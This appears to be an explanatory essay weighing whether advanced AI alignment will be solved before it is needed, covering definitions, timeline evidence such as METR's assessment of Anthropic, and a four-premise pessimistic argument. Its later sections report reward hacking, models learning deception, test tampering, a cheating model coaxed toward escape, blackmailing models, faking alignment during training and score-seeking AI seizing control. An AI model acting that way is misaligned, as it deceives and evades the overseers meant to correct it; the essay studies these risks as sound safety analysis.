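# Will humanity get advanced AI safety right in time? The pessimistic case, the optimistic case and what a partial win would look like

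## What would it mean to get AI safety right, and in time for what?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the field deals with existing systems, such as chatbots that give dangerous advice or programs that help criminals break into computers. Its oldest and most contentious question is about AI far more capable than people, which does not exist yet. Will anyone know how to make it safe before someone builds it? The leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can do. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism on the subject, gives reasons to think that progress will not stop at that level.

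Worries about controlling advanced AI predate the technology. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom developed these ideas into a systematic argument in his widely read book *Superintelligence* (2014). In mid-2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists reasons to expect failure. He wrote it just before most of the field turned to the language models that now dominate AI.

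### The terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Those situations matter most because a model can behave perfectly in every case its developers tested and still go wrong in one nobody foresaw.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws this comparison in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and says it exists because AI might have such an impact. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, though definitions vary slightly. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, requires only that the system beat the best human, but at every mental task, as he told Mounk in the interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first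 essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, requires a wide margin but exempts tasks that leave no room for one, such as tic-tac-toe. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, because millions of copies of a merely competent system working day and night might be enough.

The clearest recent definition of AI takeover comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the first of his Hinton Lectures, in November 2026, he described a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This could happen without a plan and without one machine taking over. Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because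 many AI systems with different aims could keep competing with each other and still together end up with all the power. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any one group arranging it.

### Three goals under one name

People use "alignment" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about progress comes from switching between these meanings.

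The everyday work of AI safety is making current models behave well. When a model lies to a user, or cheats at a programming task by tampering with the tests, researchers read the record of what it did, find the fault, change the training and check again. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this process works because a person can check directly whether the behaviour was acceptable, so researchers know what to correct. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

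Aligning AI of about human level is a different task, and it matters mainly because of what such AI could do next. Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers only need to build an automated alignment researcher, a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could then let it take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Researchers could still read and judge its work because it would fall within their own expertise.

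With superintelligence the loop breaks, because the system may do things too complicated for anyone to follow, with faults too subtle to catch. Leike, who also works at Anthropic, compares the task to raising a score on a test that you cannot look at and do not fully trust. He describes himself as more optimistic than he has ever been, but still calls this an unsolved problem.

The pseudonymous writer plex, in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), thinks that people who equate the easier job of aligning today's products with aligning superintelligence are giving much of the field a false sense of security. In plex's view, a model is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that strips the safeguards from other models. Readers objected that this test is too strict. They argued that a well-meaning model might reasonably write such code if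 it believed it was helping to defend against an attack, and that a society could police dangerous AI through surveillance, as it does nuclear weapons, without relying on every model to refuse. These objections weaken the test more than the distinction between the two jobs. One commenter drew that distinction better, between local alignment, which is good behaviour within a known range of conditions, and asymptotic alignment, which requires grounds for confidence that uncertainty about the system's alignment shrinks as it does more work.

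The main question is whether aligning human-level AI would lead to aligning superintelligence. Leike reasons that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as they are could too. Hubinger supports the plan but sees a circularity in it, because someone has to align the automated researcher first, and that may already require solving some of the hard parts of alignment.

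### What could happen

The possible results fall into four groups, and only one of them is a full solution.

Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved if people avoid losing control, build superintelligent agents, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get those agents to do their most useful work. This standard is lower than it may sound. It does not require that the agents fully share human values, that the same methods work for the most powerful AI physically possible, or that the safety lasts forever. Meeting it would not even guarantee safety in the near term, since one developer could solve the problem while a careless rival's system is already out of control.

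In a partial win, humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover without a general solution to alignment. The simplest way is to not build superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith calls "avoiding" the problem. Another, which he calls "handling" it, is to build them but use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. Neither approach necessarily gives up the benefits of superintelligence, since narrow systems, or fast systems only somewhat better than people, might provide most of them. If the benefits are lost, Carlsmith calls the outcome "costly non-failure" and says people should accept it if they must. How good the resulting world would be is a separate question.

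Counting only deaths would miss an AI takeover that leaves survivors. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he says, the takeover would end human self-determination.

The last result is extinction. MIRI expects this if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Soares agrees, and means that literally everyone on the planet would die.

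Some bad futures involve no AI takeover. If people freely hand their institutions to AI systems, and those systems never seek power that nobody meant them to have, Carlsmith does not count the result as a loss of control, though he allows that it could still be bad. Nor does he count a case where a dictator's AI general invades a neighbouring country on the dictator's orders, because the general is doing what its user intends. Alignment in the narrow sense is only about how well a system follows intentions, regardless of whose they are.

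### The deadline is a level of capability

"In time" means before AI becomes so capable that people can no longer correct a mistake, whatever the date.

Engineers can learn from failures below that level by investigating them and fixing the cause. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano told reporters before his lectures that this and similar events had done only very small-scale harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He said the same behaviour in very powerful systems might do "irreversible harms". After a failure on that scale, there might be nobody in a position to repair anything.

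Ordinary experimental science also depends on conditions that would fail past this level. Plex lists several: a researcher can normally repeat an experiment as often as she likes without ending the world if her theory is wrong, what she studies does not know about her or fake its data, and the results are not the product of a superhuman effort to persuade her. Anthropic made a related point using chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but the novice has little hope of spotting the grandmaster's.

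The deadline depends on both how capable AI systems are and how much power people have already given them. Carlsmith describes a spectrum. At one end, a system sits in a secure laboratory with no job, and would need extraordinary abilities to escape and take over. At the other, AI systems already run the companies, the courts and the armed forces, and would need much less ability to do so. A society can therefore bring its own deadline forward by putting AI systems in charge of more, even if the models don't improve.

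People may also fail to recognize the moment when it comes. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. People are more likely to miss the moment if AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Christiano thinks developers will quite likely lose the ability to control what they are producing at some point in a rapid version of that process, and he doubts that their methods of assessing risk are mature enough to notice, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

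The effective deadline is even earlier for anyone relying on an automated alignment researcher, because developers have to build that system and establish that it can be trusted with enough time left for it to do the work. Hubinger notes that the work could take a while, and that developers racing each other might not have that much time.

### A race between two unknowns

Whether humanity gets AI safety right in time therefore depends on how hard the problem is and how long there is to work on it, and nobody knows either. The most widely used picture of the difficulty is a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which Hubinger reproduces in his post. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, and P vs. NP in between. P vs. NP is an unsolved problem in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem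 whose answer it can quickly check.

The labels are suggestive but vague. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to quantify them by using AI models to estimate the person-years of work (one person working full time for a year) each represents.

| Label | What the estimate covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No estimate | – |
| Steam engine | Making steam power reasonably safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
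| Apollo | Rocketry from the first theory to the end of the programme, 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P vs. NP | Work so far on a problem still open after 55 years | 3,000–6,000 |
| Impossible | No amount of work is enough | – |

On the same rough accounting, AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work. These figures are very loose. Different AI models were given much the same question about AI safety, and in one case their ranges did not overlap. But the table shows, as the chart does not, that beyond Apollo the scale no longer measures how much work a problem takes, but how far the answer depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. A government can buy work, but money is much worse at buying new ideas.

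The chart also doesn't show whether people can fail at a problem and try again. Steam and rocket engineers learned from burst boilers and crashed rockets. Even if solving alignment took no more work than developing the steam engine, the attempt could still end in disaster if the decisive part had to go right the first time.

Olah's chart shows people's views as curves spread over the scale, and a spread of this kind holds more information than a yes or a no. The chance of solving alignment in time is a sum over the levels of difficulty:

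P(solved in time) = Σ p(d) × q(d)

Here p(d) is the chance that the true difficulty is d, and q(d) is the chance of finishing the work before the deadline at that difficulty. In an invented example, one person gives a 40% chance that the problem is as hard as the steam engine and a 60% chance that it is as hard as Apollo. Another gives 40% to trivial and 60% to impossible. If current plans would certainly solve a steam-engine problem in time and certainly not an Apollo one, both people put the chance of success at 40%. If extra time and money would give an Apollo-sized problem an even chance, the first person's figure rises to 70%, since half of 60% is 30%. The second person's stays at 40%, and if the problem is impossible, the only thing that could help is not building the technology. So the two agree on the chance that alignment will be solved in time, but they should disagree completely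 about what to do.

Real views differ in the same way. Hubinger expects success if alignment is trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, and he doubts that the problem is as hard as P vs. NP but doesn't rule that out. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the difficulty between the steam engine and Apollo and guesses that the field is 10% to 20% of the way there, but still concludes that the work will very likely not be done in time. Someone who thinks the problem is only moderately hard can therefore still be pessimistic about the outcome if time is short.

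The time available is just as uncertain, with serious forecasts ranging from a few years to several decades. It is also linked to the difficulty, because AI that automates research could both speed up safety work and bring the deadline closer. It depends partly on choices people have yet to make. Christiano puts the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. He stresses that this is a subjective judgement, not the output of a model, and he hopes the real chance is much lower because he does not expect developers to go quite that fast.

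## How much time is left?

The simplest way to estimate how much time is left is to extend past trends. This works as long as the causes of past progress continue at the same rate. People did nearly all the research behind past progress in AI. Once AI systems do a good part of it, each improvement in the models also speeds up the work on the next ones. Because of this feedback, known as recursive self-improvement, an estimate based on past trends will overstate the time left.

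Suppose, for illustration, that at the old pace AI would take ten years to reach the level at which people can no longer correct it. At a steady twice that pace, it would take five. If development instead starts at twice the old pace and doubles in speed every year, developers make two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second, and the remaining four in the first half of the third. AI then reaches that level in two and a half years, a quarter of the time it would have taken at the old pace.

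AI can help a great deal, though, without setting off a runaway process. Suppose people improve the models by one unit, the improved models contribute a further r units, those lead to another r² units, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total is 2, so AI's help doubles the gain and then fades. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress would continue until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of chips. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, which is not his, that would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would add only 11% to 25% to what people achieve. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could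 be doing the same.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A few companies hold most of the evidence about this loop. On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published an outside assessment of one of them, Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with key employees.

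The clearest result comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one number using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range allows for ways the index might be misleading.

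Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anyone who followed only the public releases would have seen less of the change.

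According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

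Including all developers, not just Anthropic, lowers the acceleration to about 1.4. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic started from behind. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the company's speed-up in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. The deadline depends on the most capable AI anywhere, so a company can catch up quickly without bringing the deadline forward.

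In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported far bigger gains, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but at most a doubling in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew of past research showing that people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

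Counting code avoids having to ask people, but it requires strong assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

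The assessment's biggest weakness is that outsiders cannot check it properly. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw everything are unsure how the evidence fits together.

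Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the business and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that securities law makes it risky for Anthropic to publish such figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market debut ends.

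### OpenAI's smaller figure

Later that month, OpenAI published its own study, which found a much smaller change in the pace of progress. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, measured from late 2024. Both rates appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

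That is a much rougher comparison than METR's. Epoch's series includes recent months as well as earlier ones, which narrows the gap between the two numbers if progress did speed up. It also begins at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited it to these models, so a baseline that starts with them already includes much of that gain. OpenAI's result is therefore good reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but weak evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic.

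OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Part of this increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

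OpenAI's researchers still supplied most of the ideas. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with every main idea behind the two latest flagship models, iXBT reports. Some specialists in the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself* described a similar limit. Claude did well on clearly specified experiments, but its judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps, and a system would need that judgement to design its own successor.

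### From one year to 2050

The shortest forecasts assume that the acceleration continues. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend holds, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and full automation will plausibly be close by the end of that year.

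Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a timeline as short as a year if nothing slows development, though he does not quite expect that condition to hold. Daniel Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development. He has moved his forecast to 2027.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This target is not an estimate of how likely the company is to succeed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

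*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with a strong record of prediction, reports much later dates for AGI. The median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The standard is demanding, because the AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR and OpenAI published their November studies.

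Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and architects, and it could become dangerous at some point in between. Someone could, without contradiction, expect automated research in 2028 and AGI as the institute defines it in the 2040s, if they thought the rest of the economy would be much harder for AI to master. Most people with very short timelines would reject that combination, because they expect automated research to produce the missing abilities quickly.

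### Why the forecasts differ so much

Disagreement about the present pace explains surprisingly little of the spread. For each estimate of that pace, the table shows how long it would take to make ten years' worth of progress at the old pace if the estimated pace held steady. The comparison is approximate because the estimates don't all use the same baseline.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for ten years of progress |
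|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's index against Epoch's | 1.17 | 8.5 years |
| METR's low case for Anthropic | 1.3 | 7.7 years |
| All developers | 1.4 | 7.1 years |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| METR's high case for Anthropic | 3 | 3.3 years |

The longest time is less than three times the shortest, but the forecasts range from one year to more than twenty. The rest of the difference must come from how far forecasters think AI still has to go and whether they expect progress to keep speeding up.

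Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect that it won't. When AI speeds up part of a job, the part it cannot do takes up more and more of the time. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Making half of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work. This may be why activity at OpenAI has grown so much more than measured progress. iXBT reports that agents' daily effort per researcher rose from half a workday to 5.7 workdays. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such figures do not by themselves show that science is moving faster. The same arithmetic allows for a late surge, because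 each further piece of work that AI takes over speeds up the whole job more than the last.

Compute could slow AI research even if AI did all the thinking, because experiments require it. OpenAI expects this constraint to matter more as others ease, according to Help Net Security. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would significantly limit progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in the result.

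Some of the recent progress may also be hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, used little compute at first, so companies could expand it quickly. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this method takes up a sizable share of total compute. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out only training compute as the explanation, and companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and data, so both findings can be true. If spending explains most of the acceleration, that acceleration should fade when budgets stop growing.

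The widest disagreement is about how well benchmarks reflect real work. Forecasters often rely on a measure METR introduced, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam compared this with data on how employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the limit at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by more than 100 times. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

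Naam's 16-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's success on much longer tasks, because he requires 80% reliability and OpenAI reports success rates below half. Even with success rates that low, a researcher running several agents can discard the failures and still save time. But a system working alone has to complete many steps in a row, and with an 80% chance of success on each, it would get through ten independent steps without an error only about one time in nine. Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to how close AI is to replacing researchers than to how much it already helps them.

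At the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*, even a hundredfold gap would close in two years. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because real-world performance at OpenAI grew far more slowly than this between June and October. His argument depends more on that trend than on the size of the gap, and five months of data from one company is weak evidence for a forecast.

Gradual trends can also hide sudden changes. OpenAI has published its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that it proves the lower score caused the jump. If Pachocki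 is right, the modest success of today's agents is weak evidence of how much warning people would get.

### Planning without a date

People who plan safety work must choose projects before anyone knows which forecast is right. With one year left, they could do little more than improve the safeguards on existing models, for example by more closely monitoring the agents that already do AI research. With 25 years, they could train a new generation of researchers and pursue theories that may not produce results for a decade.

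Suppose someone thinks deadlines of one, five and 25 years are equally likely. A six-month project would finish in time in all three cases, a three-year project in two, and a ten-year project in only one. The ten-year project is still a better choice than the six-month one if its result would be worth more than three times as much. So even someone who fears a very short deadline has reason to support some slow work, as does someone who expects decades to support some work that would be ready next year. Long projects that produce something usable every year are especially valuable, because some of their results would be ready even if the deadline came early.

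AI may not speed up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the index behind it favours results that are easy to check. Much of the work on aligning superintelligence does not produce such results. Even on more practical work, such as building environments for training and evaluating models, OpenAI's agents succeeded only 29% of the time, iXBT reports. For now, OpenAI is adding human effort, and it says its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September.

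All of this is still needed if timelines are long. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's case against an explosion on his blog, is agnostic about the argument but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not Naam is right. If Smith is right, a researcher starting today has time to finish one ten-year project but not two.

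## Why might alignment not be solved before it is needed?

A short deadline is dangerous only if the safety work takes longer. Pessimists give many reasons to expect that it will, and most of them fit into an argument with four premises:

1. Training rewards the appearance of good behaviour, so models learn to seek high scores, and punishing them for cheating can teach them to cheat more carefully.
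2. The methods that keep today's models in line depend on people understanding what a model has done, and those methods will fail once people no longer can.
3. AI weak enough to study safely differs from the first AI that nobody can stop, so the test that matters comes once, without a second try.
4. Developers who are competing with each other will explain away the warnings they get.

If all four premises are true, training creates a fault that people cannot see and get no chance to repair, and they do not stop because of it. The argument needs every premise to be true, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give all four together only a 41% chance. Reaching 90% would take about 97% confidence in each. Neither figure is the chance of disaster, because AI could also go wrong in ways that this argument leaves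 out.

### 1. Models learn to seek high scores

Developers want to reward good work, but they can reward only what a person or a program marks as good. When the two differ, training strengthens whatever behavior earned the mark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a harmless case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race.

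The same thing can happen when the reward is approval. In a Stanford experiment described in IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip*, language models competed in sales, politics and social media to win over an audience played by another model. The researchers then trained the models on the texts that won. They didn't intend to reward lying, but it helped the models win. In sales, performance improved by 6.3% and deceptive claims rose by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts.

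Christiano devoted much of his first Hinton Lecture to this problem. Developers keep the models that score highest, so they end up with models that aim for high scores. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) states as a general rule that punishing such models for cheating teaches them to cheat more carefully. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on his podcast, summarises the claim more cautiously, saying that punishment sometimes has this effect.

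Alignment might not be solved in time because training can penalize only the cheating that graders catch. Suppose a model gains one point for a success and loses one if a grader catches it cheating, and that honest work succeeds half the time, for an average of 0.5 points. A clumsy trick that graders catch nine times in ten averages −0.8, so training removes it. A subtle trick that they catch one time in ten averages 0.8, so training reinforces it. A penalty of more than four points would make honest work score higher than the subtle trick. But no penalty would deter a trick that graders never catch, and harsh penalties also punish honest work that a grader mistakes for cheating.

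Christiano argues that wanting a high score could lead an AI to try to take over the world. If a model can do best by controlling the process that scores it, anyone who might take that control away becomes an obstacle. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he thinks such systems would prefer people to be distracted and the tools people rely on to be compromised. The systems might then take over a company, spread across the internet and recruit human allies. Mowshowitz accepts the logic but suspects that many people don't believe in this escalation, and he lists ways it could stop early. The AI might collect its reward and lose interest, or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage.

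The habit of cheating may also spread less than Christiano fears. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many kinds of test but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do both when they said they would grade its response and put a grader where the model could plainly see it.

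This is good evidence that a model can seek high scores without this changing its whole character. It is weaker evidence that score-seeking will stay confined to graded tasks, because almost any job can be made to look like one.

### 2. People lose the ability to check

Developers can at least try to correct the cheating they see, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* Hubinger considers what happens when they can't see it. He divides alignment into outer alignment, the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, and inner alignment, the problem of making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check.

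In his view, developers have not yet faced the oversight problem. The record of what a model did can be so long that people use other models to help them read it, but humans can understand everything in it. Developers have faced the inner alignment problem, but only in an easy form, because the models that turned out to have bad motives wrote their reasoning in plain words or revealed their motives in staged scenarios.

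Early in 2024, Hubinger named three ways training might produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. The table compares those estimates with his view in November 2025.

| How the fault arises | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, in forms that are easy to detect |
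| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent with its own lasting goals | 20–25% | Has hardly come up yet, and remains his biggest worry |

If the three dangers were independent, which Hubinger does not claim, his 2024 figures would imply a 32% to 43% chance that at least one proved catastrophic. After nearly two years of good news about text prediction, his lower figure for that danger reduces the range only slightly, to 29% to 39%, because text prediction was never the main danger.

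Misaligned characters become more dangerous as models become more capable. A language model can play many characters, including its prediction of how a hostile superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays that character badly and earns little reward for it, so training doesn't reinforce it, but a stronger model could play it well. Hubinger thinks the blackmailing models in recent experiments imitated AI villains from fiction, which are easy to spot, and that later training may favour characters much better at hiding that they are misaligned.

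Hubinger worries more about training AI on long tasks. An AI trained to run a company for years is rewarded for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation, and it has to pursue goals consistently. If those goals are wrong, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes them. It then earns the same rewards as an honest agent would, so training doesn't correct its goals. Developers had done little training of this kind by late 2025, but Hubinger saw them moving towards it and pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

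Christiano also has doubts about training on human feedback, the method he helped invent. He told BetaKit and other media that it "will probably break down at some point". He expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review each other. People could refuse to approve anything they did not understand, but they would then lose much of the benefit of building the systems.

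People can sometimes check work they could never have done. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however strange the idea behind it. But this is of limited help with alignment, because nobody knows how to state "this model is safe" as a theorem.

Researchers are also working on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check more than they could alone. For example, a weaker model that they trust can monitor a stronger one. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says the basic methods have worked better than he expected, but he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

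Hubinger puts more hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He argues that a smarter model will be better at faking good behaviour during a test, but not clearly better at keeping signs of the pretence out of its own thinking. If researchers could read that thinking, they could keep finding and fixing faults after the model's behaviour had stopped revealing them.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes that the hard parts of alignment are still untested. The commenter argues that today's models are already very capable without being ruthless optimisers, and that they start out so benign that training would have to push very hard to change them, probably harder than it ever will. This is a fair objection to the claim that current models provide almost no evidence either way. But it depends on how much reinforcement learning developers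 do, and Hubinger worries about a future in which they do far more.

### 3. The decisive test comes only once

The premise that humanity gets only one try refers to the first time people rely on their safety methods with an AI that could defeat them. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems before then, and have already run thousands of experiments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that while AI is too weak to defeat humanity, developers can study it, correct it and switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, the safety methods must already work. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test it on the ground for as long as they like, but they may have no way to reach a fault that appears only in space.

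For alignment, the biggest difference between a weak AI system and a powerful one is what it could get away with. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. A weak system never faces one, so its developers cannot easily tell whether it behaves well because its motives are good or because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly. Similarly, a bank that leaves $20 on the counter learns little about whether a cashier would steal $1 million. Leaving out the full million would tell it more, but the bank could lose the money. Researchers can stage fake opportunities to go rogue, but this works only while the model takes them for real ones, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests.

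New abilities can also undo behaviour that used to be reliable. The sex drive evolution gave people stayed the same, but it stopped dependably leading to children once they were clever enough to invent contraception. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems particularly when AI goes from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because the range of things it can do, including hiding and deceiving, "expands radically". That change could be quick. MIRI notes that within a year, AI playing the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

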